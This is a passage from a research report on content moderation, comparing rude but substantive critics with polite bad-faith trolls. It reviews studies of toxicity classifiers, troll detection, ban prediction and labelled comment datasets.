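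A study by Lee and colleagues (2024), also cited by Habibi and colleagues, came closer to real moderation because it used actual posts from a neighbourhood social network and looked at people's flags as well as software. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being the targets of racism as toxic. The comparison posts described bad experiences that did not involve race, so the unpleasantness of the subject is unlikely to explain the gap. Human users also flagged the posts about racism disproportionately, so replacing a classifier with user reports would not remove the bias. In a follow-up experiment, witnessing this kind of suppression had a negative effect on Black Americans.

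People who write about racism can also lose posts under rules that have little to do with rudeness. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how Facebook deleted a post about racism in 2019 and warned its writer, Wysinger, that she would face a 72-hour ban if she posted it again. Facebook treated her remarks about white men as hate speech against a group defined by a protected characteristic. A moderator who ignored tone might have removed the post under the same rule. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does document a removal, whereas most of the studies scored texts without showing that they were removed.

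### The case for penalising tone

Sites have good reasons to discourage rudeness. Habibi and colleagues cite research showing that toxic language can lower people's well-being, put them off taking part and silence minority groups in particular. In *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) conclude that exposure to incivility also fuels further toxic comments. They add that the people who choose to comment are not typical of the public.

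Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. A strict classifier may mistake their banter for abuse, but a lenient site will expose them to more abuse.

Habibi and colleagues deliberately left out people's reactions, so their comparison with four lost topics reflects the tweets that a filter deletes but not those that people might write if the insults were gone. The range of opinion could grow despite the deletions if a calmer site attracted enough people who had stayed away, or shrink further than the simulation suggests if the angriest critics left. Settling this would take an experiment on a live platform that tracked both who left and who joined.

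In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025), Seckin, Truong and colleagues studied how people respond to a post's wording, using 1.44 million Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023 that each had five to ten direct replies. They scored the posts and replies with OpenAI's moderation model. About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% received at least one toxic reply. The reported overlap between these two groups was 6% of all posts, which implies that about three quarters of the toxic posts got a toxic reply, compared with about half of the others.

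Rude posts attract more rude replies, but they are so few that almost nine in ten posts with toxic replies were not toxic themselves. Removing every toxic post would therefore have left most of the toxic exchanges in place. Across all posts, the correlation between a post's toxicity and that of its replies was only 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. A score for how likely people were to argue about a post predicted the toxicity of its replies better, with a correlation of 0.48.

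Among the controversial posts, wording still correlated with how toxic the replies were. Posts with a larger share of questions got less toxic replies (−0.44). The correlation was weaker for hedges such as "perhaps" (−0.16) and close to zero for expressions of thanks (−0.06). Name-calling went with more toxic replies (0.36), but the researchers measured it by counting proper nouns, so a post that merely names several politicians would count.

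The study can't show that polite wording caused the better replies. The sample included forums such as r/NoStupidQuestions, where people expect questions and may answer them more kindly than in r/politics. The researchers also left out posts and replies that moderators or users had deleted, which probably included many of the worst. A classifier scored the replies, and it may have rated sarcastic ones as civil.

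Fewer toxic replies also don't prove that a discussion is better. Seckin and colleagues compare two posts about climate change. One called somebody an "idiot" for dismissing it as a hoax, and ranked in the 92nd percentile for toxic replies. The other asked, "couldn't everyone just move to a cooler place", and ranked in the 6th. The second writer may have been a sincere beginner, or may have been testing how many people would patiently answer, like the writer of comment 4.

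## Signs of bad faith beyond rude words

A moderator can often see what someone does after posting a comment, though not why they wrote it. The person who wondered whether everyone could move to a cooler place may consider the answers and drop the idea, or ignore them and ask again the next day. Software can measure some of this conduct if a site gives it the whole thread and the writer's history. This conduct doesn't prove bad faith, because sincere people sometimes do the same things.

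### Conduct within a thread

The best-known polite form of bad faith is sealioning, in which commenters keep asking for evidence or explanations that others have already given and insist that they only want a civil debate. Each request looks reasonable by itself. The word comes from a 2014 strip in the web comic *Wondermark*, in which a woman says she could do without sea lions and a sea lion follows her home, courteously asking her to justify herself. Comment 4 on the traffic study is an example, because its writer has already received the answer twice.

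Sealioning combines several kinds of conduct that software could look for separately.

| Conduct | How software could measure it | Innocent conduct that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring answers | The share of questions and objections that a user leaves unanswered while still posting in the thread | One person faces a dozen replies and answers three |
| Shifting the topic | Low similarity between a post and the posts just before it | Someone raises a relevant point that nobody had thought of |
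| Misquoting | Quoted words that don't match the original, or a paraphrase that a language model judges not to follow from it | An honest misreading |
| Repeating settled questions | Pairs of similar questions from the same user, with an answer in between | The answer missed the point |
| Asking much and conceding nothing | The ratio of a user's questions to their answers, and a count of phrases such as "fair point" | An expert questions a weak study and is right |

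Similarity is the easiest of these to compute. A simple version, cosine similarity, counts the words that two texts share and adjusts for their length. If no word occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

similarity = shared words / √(words in text A × words in text B)

Similarity to the earlier comment will not by itself separate a distraction from a useful new point, because both differ from what came before. Suppose a resident writes "Count the cars again in October" and somebody replies "What about the mayor's salary?" The two texts share only "the", so their cosine similarity, based on word counts, is 1/√(6 × 5), or 0.18. Another reply, "Schools reopen in September", gives the reason for an autumn count, but it shares only "in" and scores 1/√(6 × 4), or 0.20. Embeddings, which capture meaning as well as wording, would do better, but they would not be enough on their own.

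Repetition is harder to measure, because the software has to judge whether anyone has answered the question. If the only reply was evasive, asking again is reasonable. An LLM can at least read the whole thread and compare the question with the replies. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) used an LLM for a related task, labelling the dynamics of public conversations with the chatbot Grok. They chose it because standard classifiers struggle with sarcasm and provocation.

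Some communities demand evidence as a defence against trolls. On Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum about Gamergate, members often had to back up their claims to show that they were not trolling, according to *The View from the Other Side* (2017). Software that treated requests for evidence as a sign of bad faith would flag the members who were trying to keep trolls out.

### Replies that do not fit

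Paakki, Vepsäläinen and Salovaara (2021), in *Disruptive online communication*, looked for signs of trolling that can be identified without knowing anyone's intent. They used conversation analysis, which studies how each turn in a conversation creates expectations about the next. A question calls for an answer, and an accusation for an admission or a denial. People who reply differently usually explain themselves when someone objects. Troll-like users don't explain themselves, and other users keep writing in the hope that they will.

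The researchers call such replies asymmetric and describe three kinds:

- **Ignoring** means leaving a question or objection unanswered while staying active in the thread. A man who mocked male cat owners replied to the jokes and skipped a question about why he was being so ignorant.
- **Mismatching** means replying to something other than the point. After a jibe about houses that smell of cats, someone asked the writer sarcastically, "Did you come up with that all by yourself?" The writer treated it as a real question and answered "yes and no".
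- **Challenging** means attacking the other person's right to ask. A commenter who kept appealing to scientific evidence against climate science, when asked whether he was a scientist, asked in return why it mattered.

The researchers went through roughly 500 threads about Brexit, climate change, cats and fitness on Reddit and three newspaper sites. They kept 68 in which someone behaved like a troll under Hardaker's six strategies and drew plenty of replies. On a shared set of conversations, the three researchers agreed 86% of the time about which contained trolling (kappa 0.73).

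| Type of reply | Troll-like users (435 posts) | Other users (828 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 193 cases | 15 cases |
| Mismatching | 67 (15%) | 31 (4%) |
| Challenging | 86 (20%) | 82 (10%) |
| Fitting reply | 52 (12%) | 166 (20%) |

The gap is large for ignoring and mismatching, but part of it comes from how the researchers sorted users. They did not count people as troll-like if they backed up a provocative claim, apologised for an accidental insult or returned to the subject. Such people are also more likely to give fitting replies. The researchers did not test the differences statistically, because many of the asymmetric replies came from the same users.

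Challenging is a weak sign on its own, since ordinary users issued almost half of the challenges. Mismatching looks like a stronger sign, with 67 of 98 cases coming from troll-like users, but these users wrote a third of all the posts in the sample. If they wrote only 5% of the posts on a site and the rates stayed the same, 100 posts would contain about 0.8 mismatches from troll-like users and 3.6 from everyone else, so only about 18% of the posts flagged for mismatching would come from troll-like users.

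Signs of bad faith can easily point to the wrong person. In a thread about a cat, one user kept asking another for sources. The second user said he had already given them and called the first a troll. Paakki and colleagues judged that the person asking was sincere and the accuser was trolling. Software that counted repeated questions would have flagged the sincere user.

Anyone can misread a post, but a person who keeps misreading it after others have pointed out the mistake is probably doing so on purpose. Behavior after a correction is therefore a better test of bad faith than any single reply, though people who are merely stubborn will fail it too.

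Paakki, Vepsäläinen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting covert disruptive behavior in online interaction by analyzing conversational features*, turned these ideas into classifiers. They combined features of individual messages with the structure of the conversation, such as which action each comment performs and how the next one responds to it. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.90 for open aggression and 0.92 for covert trolling, better than earlier approaches. Even so, a site could not act on their results alone. If 5 in 100 conversations involved trolling, and the trolling model were right about 92% of those and 92% of the rest, it would flag 4.6 of the five and 7.6 of the other 95, so most of the flagged conversations would not involve trolling.

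The actions themselves are also hard to label. The 2024 classifiers used a general language model, with no training for the task, to recognise ten kinds of action. In *Implicit and Indirect*, Paakki, Toivanen and Kajava (2025) had three people label Finnish Facebook comments about Covid and the war in Ukraine. The labellers disagreed most about actions such as accusations and challenges, which matter most for trolling. One comment answered a religious tribute to Donald Trump with "hallelujah!", which could be praise or mockery.

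Other troll detectors rely mainly on wording. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built TrollHunter, which recognises troll-like language with 89% accuracy from features such as simple wording, abusive terms and the targeting of named people or groups. Such a tool may be least useful in political debate. In the 2024 doctoral thesis *Asymmetric Conversational Strategies*, Paakki concludes that hobby discussions attract open trolling and political ones attract deceptive trolling. In the 2021 sample, 26 of the 41 cases of open aggression came from threads about cats and fitness, while 36 of the 47 cases of covert provocation came from threads about Brexit and climate change.

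### What a posting history adds

A site also has records of how its users have behaved before. In *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015) studied 18 months of comments on CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN, nearly 40 million posts by 1.7 million users. They compared users whom moderators later banned with equally active users who were never banned.

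Several differences appeared on all three sites, though most were small:

- **Volume.** Before matching users by activity, the researchers found that a typical future-banned user on CNN wrote 264 posts, against 22 for an average user. Posts per day are easy to count, but enthusiasts and lonely people also post a lot.
- **Replies provoked.** Future-banned users got more replies per post. So does anyone who holds an unpopular view in a crowd that disagrees.
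- **Deletions.** On CNN, moderators deleted an average of 124 posts by each of these users before banning them. A site whose filter removes rude comments will produce the same record for a rude dissenter.
- **Concentration.** Future-banned users wrote more posts in each thread they joined. People who are deep in a real argument do the same.

A site could also check whether a user repeats the same conduct, for instance by counting the threads in which they asked a question again after getting an answer. A pattern is better evidence of bad faith than a single quarrel, although a specialist who sees the same mistake under every article may also keep making the same objection.

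The researchers then tried to predict bans from a user's first ten posts. Their model's AUC averaged 0.82, and 0.80 with only the first five posts. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen user who was later banned above one who was not, so 0.5 is guessing. The text of the posts was the weakest evidence, with an AUC of 0.62 on CNN, while the share of posts that moderators had deleted reached 0.73 alone.

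In a test where half of the users were later banned, one in five of the users the model flagged was a false positive. The reported figures imply that it caught about 64% of the users who were later banned and wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. Moderators banned about 3.3% of CNN's users, so among 1,000 users the model would catch about 21 of the 33 banned users and wrongly flag about 155 others. Only about one flag in eight would be right. The real result might be somewhat better, because most users post less than the ones in the test and are easier to tell apart from trolls.

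The model also predicts moderators' decisions rather than detecting bad faith. It caught 99% of the future-banned users who had more than half of their posts deleted, but only 41% of those who had a smaller share deleted. A skilful, polite troll is more likely to be in the second group or never be banned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who start arguments while appearing normal might behave quite differently from the users they studied.

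Deleting users' posts may even make their later posts worse. The researchers paired users whose first five posts were of similar quality, but where moderators had deleted at least four posts by one user and at most one by the other. The users who had lost more posts went on to write worse ones. The deletions may not have caused this decline. The researchers measured quality with a classifier trained on crowd workers' ratings, which it predicted only moderately well (AUC 0.70), so the moderators may have seen faults that it missed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a string of early deletions as proof of bad character.

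### Trolling as a passing state

Many people who behave like trolls do so only occasionally. For *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues recruited 667 Americans to take a quiz and then comment on an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some got an easy quiz. Others got one so hard that they averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, then learned they had done worse than average, which put them in a bad mood. The comment section opened with either three troll posts or three milder ones.

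Among people who took the easy quiz and saw the milder comments, 35% of posts counted as trolling. Either a bad mood or troll posts alone raised the share to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%.

Even the lowest of these figures is high because the researchers defined trolling broadly, counting any post that was offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke anger, "whether intentional or not". Their examples include personal insults but also a remark that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president. The experiment therefore shows that circumstances can make ordinary people rude or disruptive, but not that a bad quiz result leads them to start sealioning.

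The researchers found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN, where they counted a post as trolling if users had flagged it. About a quarter of the flagged posts came from people with no earlier flags. In exchanges of at least five posts, users flagged a newcomer's fifth post 2% of the time when they had flagged none of the first four, 7% when they had flagged one, and 49% when they had flagged all four. Part of this rise may occur because users probably read more critically after finding one bad post.

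A model that used only the previous posts in a discussion also predicted flags better (AUC 0.74) than one that used a user's whole history of flags (0.66). But Cheng and colleagues left out banned users, many of whom were persistent trolls, so the comparison probably understates the importance of personal history.

A permanent "troll" label will therefore often mislead, because the person may only have had a bad evening. It also encourages moderators to read later comments less generously. In the 2015 study, moderators were more likely to delete posts from the end of a banned user's time on a site than posts of similar quality from the beginning.

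A site could instead limit its response to the episode. In the CNN data, users who had just had a post flagged were about twice as likely as similar users to have their next post in another discussion flagged (4.6% against 2.1%), and the risk fell as more time passed between the posts. That favours a forced pause over a ban, although the risk may fall because people with more self-control wait longer before posting again.

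Models that judge people can also use traits unrelated to conduct. *Understanding Conflicts in Online Conversations*, a study of disputes that Facebook group members reported to administrators, found that a commenter's gender and earlier involvement in negative activity strongly predicted conflict. A site that used such a model would treat equally heated comments differently depending on whether a man or a woman wrote them.

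### Polite persistence on Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires editors to be civil and to write from a neutral point of view (POV). Editors use the term "civil POV pushing" for staying polite while working steadily to slant an article. Typically, an editor might spend months asking for a little more space for a fringe theory, citing weak sources, thanking everyone for their patience and reopening the matter whenever new people arrive.

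No single message breaks the civility rule, so administrators who judge messages one by one find little to act on. The editors who keep answering get tired, and some leave or lose their temper. An editor who swears is then the easiest to punish, and a toxicity classifier would flag the same person. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), a study of Wikipedia discussions that began civilly and turned into personal attacks, suggests that such breakdowns may do more damage than trolling, because people can choose to ignore a troll.

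Many POV pushers sincerely believe in their cause, so it is unclear whether they act in bad faith. Wikipedia can sanction them without settling that question. Every edit and message stays in a public history, which editors can use to show that someone has raised the same proposal many times and ignored the replies. Administrators can then ban the person from the topic while leaving them free to edit elsewhere. They base the ban on how the person's conduct affects others, which people can observe, rather than on a guess about motive. This takes a lot of work, because somebody has to read months of discussion and assemble the case.

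### When polite text costs nothing

Until recently, a long, courteous and well-organised comment was some evidence of good faith because it took time to write. LLMs have removed most of that effort. A troll can ask one for twenty polite versions of comment 4, each with a different opening and a plausible reference to traffic research, and post them from twenty accounts. Counting shared words will miss many of the repetitions, and counting posts per account will show only one post from each.

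In 2021, when people could still recognise most chatbots easily, Paakki and colleagues warned of cheap "trollbots". They pointed out that trolling needs less skill than real conversation, since a troll only has to keep others writing and doesn't have to understand their replies. Answering properly still takes a person effort. If a city official needs ten minutes to answer a question, 48 generated questions use up an eight-hour working day.

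Signs of machine writing don't identify trolls either. Someone writing in a second language may ask an LLM to tidy up a sincere comment. Concessions are no longer good evidence of good faith, because a model can add "That's a fair point" before repeating the same question. Conduct that depends on the particular exchange, such as answering a specific objection or producing a document that others can check, is harder to fake. But to detect it, software has to judge the substance of the replies.

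### The persistent abrasive critic

Suppose the writer of comment 2 is a retired traffic engineer who comments under every article about the bus lane. In one month she has posted 40 times, mostly to demand an October count that the city has not done. She calls officials clowns, sets off long arguments and has never conceded anything, because nobody has shown she is wrong. The site's toxicity filter has deleted a third of her posts.

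Her history resembles that of users who are later banned. She posts often, provokes replies, repeats her questions and has a long record of deletions. If the site feeds that record into a model that looks for trolls, it ends up using its earlier judgements of her tone as evidence about her motives. It could leave the deletions out and lose little predictive power, since the AUC in the 2015 study fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 without any information from moderators. But that model still used votes and reports from other readers, who may also mistake an irritating opponent for a troll. *The discursive construction of trolling on British and Hungarian political blogs*, a doctoral thesis, found that users there portrayed trolls as "bad debaters and uncooperative troublemakers".

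The engineer would do better if the site looked at how she responds to other people. It could check whether anyone has answered her question, whether she quotes the study correctly, whether she admits mistakes when someone points them out, and whether her insults follow insults from others. Hardaker distinguishes flaming, which is rudeness in response to a perceived threat, from trolling, where the rudeness is an end in itself. Paakki and colleagues likewise did not count aggression as troll-like if earlier insults sufficiently justified it.

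She might still fail some of these checks. With ten people shouting at her, she will leave many replies unanswered, and after a month of being ignored she may start to misread sincere ones. These signs also take time to appear. Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Needling Through the Threads*, note that signals based on a discussion's structure often emerge only once the discussion has matured, which limits their use for immediate decisions. A toxicity filter can delete comment 2 within seconds, before anyone has answered it, so no one learns how she would have responded to an answer.

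The site can use the counts to choose which accounts a person reviews, but the reviewer needs to read the threads before deciding anything. In her case, the reviewer mainly needs to find out whether the city has repeated the count. If it has not, her fortieth request is as reasonable as her first, however rudely she puts it.

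## Labelled datasets and what their labels measure

To train software to help reviewers tell rude critics from bad-faith trolls, a site would need many examples labelled by people. Researchers have published dozens of datasets of labelled comments. Nearly all of them record how rude a comment is, and some also record whether it contributes anything, but few record whether it was made in good faith.

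The table compares the datasets most relevant to rude dissent and polite trolling. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa but works with any number of raters.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | What raters saw | Agreement (alpha) | Tone and faith separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Detox, toxicity part | 160,000 talk-page comments | Five steps from toxic to healthy | The comment alone | 0.59 | No, tone only |
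| Civil Comments | 1.8 million news comments | Toxicity | The comment alone | – | No, tone only |
| SFU corpus, labelled part | 1,121 news comments | Constructive or not; four levels of toxicity | The comment and the article | 0.49 (constructive), 0.18 (toxic) | No label for faith |
| Constructive Comments Corpus | 12,000 news comments | Constructive or not; ten characteristics | The comment and the article | 0.71 | No label for faith |
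| UIT-ViCTSD | 10,000 Vietnamese news comments | Constructive or not; toxic or not | – | 0.59 | No label for faith |
| GermEval 2021 | About 4,200 German Facebook comments | Toxic; engaging; fact-claiming | – | – | No label for faith |
| Yahoo News corpus | 9,200 comments and 2,400 threads | Tone and persuasiveness of comments; quality of threads | The thread | – | No label for faith |
| Unhealthy Comments Corpus | 44,355 news comments | Healthy or not; seven kinds of subtle hostility | The comment alone | 0.31 to 0.39 | Both in one label |
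| Appropriateness Corpus | 2,191 arguments | 14 flaws | The argument and its topic | 0.45 overall | Partly |
| Wikipedia dispute tactics | 213 disputes | The tactic in each post | The dispute | – | Conduct, not faith |
| Wikipedia edit quality | Edits to articles | Damaging or not; good faith or not | The edit | – | Faith, but not tone |

### Tone alone

For the toxicity part of Wikipedia Detox, about ten raters judged each comment on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019), which used the data to train classifiers, gives "You are a big fat idiot, stop spamming my userspace" as an example of a toxic comment. The writer may have had a valid complaint about spam, but the scale did not measure whether complaints were valid.

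Turning the ratings into a yes-or-no label loses more information. The researchers labelled a comment toxic if at least three raters called it toxic and those raters outnumbered the ones who called it healthy. A comment that four raters found toxic and five found healthy therefore went into the training data with the same non-toxic label as one that no rater found toxic.

Another version of the Wikipedia data, from a competition on the machine-learning website Kaggle, has six yes-or-no labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) adds up the labels to get a scale from 0 to 6. A comment that is toxic, obscene and insulting scores 3, while a toxic threat without swearing scores 2.

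Civil Comments contains 1.8 million comments, released by Borkan and colleagues, from news sites that used a commenting platform of the same name. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. But the data include the links between replies, and that study used them to rebuild 270,967 threads with about 1.25 million comments. Language models then labelled each reply with and without the comment it answered. Other researchers could show the same threads to people and ask them to judge whether replies were in good faith, as well as their tone.

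### Rude comments that contribute something

Some datasets label toxicity separately from constructiveness, which is close to what this report calls substance. For *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus*, Kolhatkar and colleagues (2020) had people judge 1,121 comments on ten opinion articles in a Canadian newspaper, *The Globe and Mail*. The raters read the article, said whether the comment was constructive and rated its toxicity on a four-level scale. They agreed moderately about constructiveness and hardly at all about toxicity.

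The researchers found no significant difference in toxicity between constructive and other comments, and concluded that constructiveness and toxicity are unrelated. Their figures support this for mild toxicity, which appeared in about 16% of the constructive comments and 15% of the others, but not for stronger toxicity. The percentages imply that 11 of the 603 constructive comments were toxic or very toxic, compared with 31 of the 518 others. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

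Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Constructive Comments*, then labelled 12,000 comments from the same newspaper, with three to five raters for each. Raters were unanimous on about two thirds of the comments. The researchers used Perspective's scores instead of human ratings for toxicity, and found practically no correlation between toxicity and constructiveness (−0.02, where −1 would mean that toxic comments were never constructive).

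This result is also limited because the newspaper had already removed the rudest comments, and a correlation tends to shrink when one end of the range is cut off. Still, it means that once a newspaper has removed the worst comments, it can't use a toxicity score to find the constructive ones among the rest.

The raters also ticked specific characteristics, such as offering evidence or being sarcastic. In a model that predicted the constructive label from these answers, a lack of substance counted three times as heavily against a comment as disrespect for other people's views (−1.17 against −0.39). Raters favoured comments they agreed with, but when one rater agreed with a comment and another disagreed, they still gave it the same constructiveness label 81% of the time.

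One comment in the SFU corpus told people to "stop whining", called Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon", attacked Hillary Clinton and asked for a better female candidate next time. All three raters found it toxic, and two also found it constructive. A toxicity classifier would give it a high score, as it would comment 2 on the traffic study, even though both comments make a point.

A constructiveness score could protect such comments, though people can game it. The simpler models that Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues trained relied mostly on length, so padding comment 4 could have raised its score. More advanced models worked about equally well on short and long comments.

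Datasets in other languages use similar labels. UIT-ViCTSD has 10,000 comments from the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, each labelled as constructive or not and as toxic or not. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *SMTCE*, report that software detected constructive comments fairly well (F1 of 0.79) and toxic ones less well (0.59). They left toxicity out of their benchmark because toxic comments were so scarce.

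GermEval 2021, a competition for German text classifiers, used Facebook comments about a political talk show. It had separate labels for toxic comments, engaging comments and comments that make a factual claim worth checking. Comment 2 says that the schools are shut in July, so it could get the third label however rude it is, but trolls can make factual claims too.

The Yahoo News corpus has labels for whole threads as well as single comments. Its makers looked for threads that were engaging, respectful "and/or" informative, so a rude but informative thread could in principle qualify. Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues used part of the corpus as training data by treating every comment in a non-constructive thread as non-constructive, which they acknowledge may add errors. For example, comment 1 would be mislabelled if it appeared in a thread full of comments like comment 3.

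### What counts as constructive

Definitions of "constructive" often include good manners. The SFU researchers told raters that constructive comments are meant to create "a civil dialogue". *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) describes Perspective's experimental score for constructiveness, which requires a comment to make its points "without disrespect or provocation". For *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), researchers labelled posts from Wikipedia debates about deleting articles as constructive or disruptive. They counted disagreement as constructive unless it came with a personal attack. Comment 2 would fail at least the last two definitions because it calls somebody an idiot.

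Language models may lean further towards politeness than people do. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) gave 103 people in India and the United States pairs of comments from threads about homophobia or Islamophobia. One comment in each pair argued from logic and facts, while the other weighed different views and sought a middle ground. People and GPT-4 both tended to find the second kind more constructive, but GPT-4 was 2.46 times as likely as people to choose it. GPT-4's reasons stressed politeness and balance, while people put more weight on logic and facts. Researchers who use a model to label constructiveness may therefore get labels that partly reflect tone when they mean to measure substance.

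The field has no shared definition, and *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) attributes slow progress to this and to a lack of good labelled data. A site that trains a model on one of these datasets also adopts that dataset's definition, whether or not it suits the site's rules.

### Subtle hostility

Price and colleagues built the Unhealthy Comments Corpus to catch condescension, sarcasm and other hostility that toxicity labels miss. Three to five people read each comment and said whether it was "healthy" and whether it was, for instance, dismissive, antagonistic or hostile (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*).

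The corpus defines healthy comments as those made in good faith that are not blatantly hostile, tend to focus on substance and generally invite engagement. A rater who thought comment 2 was sincere and relevant but hostile would have had to weigh these qualities against each other to give one answer. The corpus therefore has no separate label for good faith.

Raters saw neither the article nor the other comments. Gilda and colleagues suggest this may have reduced bias, but it also kept raters from recognising repeated questions like comment 4. Raters also had low agreement on the kinds of hostility, with alphas between 0.31 and 0.39. About 95% of the comments counted as healthy, partly because they too came from the moderated pages of *The Globe and Mail*. Much of the English evidence about constructive and subtly hostile comments therefore comes from comments by one newspaper's readers.

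Sarcasm was the hardest kind of hostility for the best model to detect. On a common word-based sentiment scale from −1 to 1, sarcastic comments were more positive on average than healthy ones (0.10 against 0.04). Comment 4 opens with "Thanks for sharing!", which would probably raise its score.

### Seriousness and openness

One dataset comes closer to labelling faith in arguments. Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, collected 2,191 arguments, mostly from debate websites, and had three people mark the flaws that made them inappropriate. Three of the flaws are especially relevant here:

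- **Toxic emotions** are emotional appeals that are deceptive or too strong to leave readers room to think. Personal attacks belong here.
- **Missing seriousness** means trolling by suggesting that the issue isn't worth discussing, or adding nothing meaningful.
- **Missing openness** means rejecting opposing arguments out of hand.

Raters found some fault with 1,182 of the arguments. At least one rater marked toxic emotions in 594, missing openness in 658 and missing seriousness in 183.

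Toxic emotions and missing seriousness were only weakly correlated (0.11). Toxic emotions and missing openness correlated more strongly (0.35), perhaps because people who refuse to listen also tend to be angry, or because raters take anger as a sign of a closed mind. The labels are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The raters agreed reasonably well about seriousness (alpha 0.51) but barely better than chance about openness (0.11). All three gave the same answer about openness for 71% of the arguments, but nearly always because none of them saw a problem. Of the 658 arguments that at least one rater marked as missing openness, the published figures imply that all three marked only about 20. The researchers counted a flaw if even one rater saw it, partly to accommodate minority views, so most of their labels for missing openness rest on the judgment of only one or two of the three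 raters.

Raters saw each argument with its topic but without replies to it. A single argument is usually weak evidence of openness, because people who reject objections out of hand tend to do so in later posts. The missing seriousness label may also partly reflect jokes, since it was often given to arguments that raters in an earlier study had found less convincing because of humour, sarcasm or bad language. Comment 4 is neither joking nor dismissive, and a rater who saw it alone would probably find nothing wrong with it.

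A model trained on the corpus did about 92% as well as the average rater across all 14 flaws. Adding the topic improved its F1 only from 0.68 to 0.69. Ziegenbein and colleagues suggest that the topic seldom changes whether an argument is appropriate, or that the text already makes the topic clear. The test did not measure whether giving the model a whole thread would help.

### Disputes and edits on Wikipedia

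In one project on disagreement in Wikipedia's talk pages, Christine De Kock and Andreas Vlachos labelled each dispute by whether it escalated to formal mediation. This label doesn't require anyone to guess the participants' motives. But a dispute can also end because one side gives up, so a patient POV pusher's victory could count as a success.

In a second project, with Tom Stafford, they labelled the tactics in 213 disputes. The tactics range from name-calling, through repeating an argument, to refuting the other side's central point. They also include derailing the discussion and conceding. Because the labels describe each post within its dispute, a researcher can see whether someone who repeats an argument has ignored a reply to it. Such conduct may point to bad faith, but the labels don't record why people did it.

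Wikipedia's edit-quality labels are the closest existing example of separating harm from motive. Volunteers judge whether an edit to an article is damaging and whether the editor seems to have made it in good faith. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has used these labels to train two models, one for each judgment. Editors who check recent changes can filter them by either model's score.

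The two questions separate cases that a single "bad edit" label would combine. A newcomer who breaks a table while trying to correct a figure makes a damaging edit in good faith, while somebody who replaces the page with swear words makes one in bad faith. An editor can explain the mistake to the first person and warn or report the second. A comment site could similarly ask raters whether a comment harms the discussion and whether its writer seems to want to contribute. They might answer yes to both for comment 2.

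The model doesn't transfer easily to comments. Most edits change something that a volunteer can check against sources, but comments often offer opinions that nobody can settle. Bad-faith edits also include plenty of obvious vandalism. A polite POV pusher's edits are more like comment 4, and a volunteer who sees only one of them has no reason to doubt its good faith. Wikipedia's habit of assuming good faith probably makes volunteers even less likely to doubt it. The labels also don't record how rudely an editor behaved towards others, because they describe edits rather than arguments.

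### Intent in rules and in data

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) shows that many platforms' rules on abuse refer to intent. Twitter's rules described hateful entities as ones that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram may allow hate speech that someone shares to challenge it, and asks them to make that intention clear. TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that attacks a group or is intended to.

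Wang and colleagues then reviewed 42 datasets of online abuse. The instructions to raters mentioned intent in 20 of the datasets. Raters got some context in 15 and had to identify the target of the abuse in 14. Only three datasets had all three features.

Of the 20 datasets that mention intent in Wang and colleagues' *Summary of datasets appendix* (2025), 12 gave raters no context for judging it and only five showed them the conversation. Across the full list, 15 datasets provided context, of which nine showed the conversation and six showed only metadata, such as a profile or an image.

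These counts probably overstate how well the datasets cover bad faith. Even where the instructions mention intent, raters may not have recorded it as a separate label. The review covered mainly hate speech and cyberbullying, where intent means wanting to hurt a person or group, but a troll can disrupt a discussion without attacking anyone.

Wang and colleagues propose that dataset makers show raters the thread, the user's history and the platform's norms, and publish answers to a standard list of questions about how they did the labelling. They propose that detection models look up the platform's policy and the user's past interactions, and explain their decisions. They also propose that sites combine automated detection with moderator feedback and user reports, after checking the reports for bias and organised campaigns.

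They also suggest that sites ask people their purpose before they post. The question might make a hot-headed critic think again, but a troll can lie. The answer could still be useful later, because a reviewer can compare it with the person's conduct. For example, the writer of comment 4 might say she wants to learn how traffic counts work and then ignore two explanations.

Giving raters more context also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that raters may interpret the same background differently and so agree less, that reading it tires them, and that reading it may invade users' privacy. Too little context can also cause disagreement, so adding context could raise or lower agreement.

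### Whether any dataset combines tone with faith

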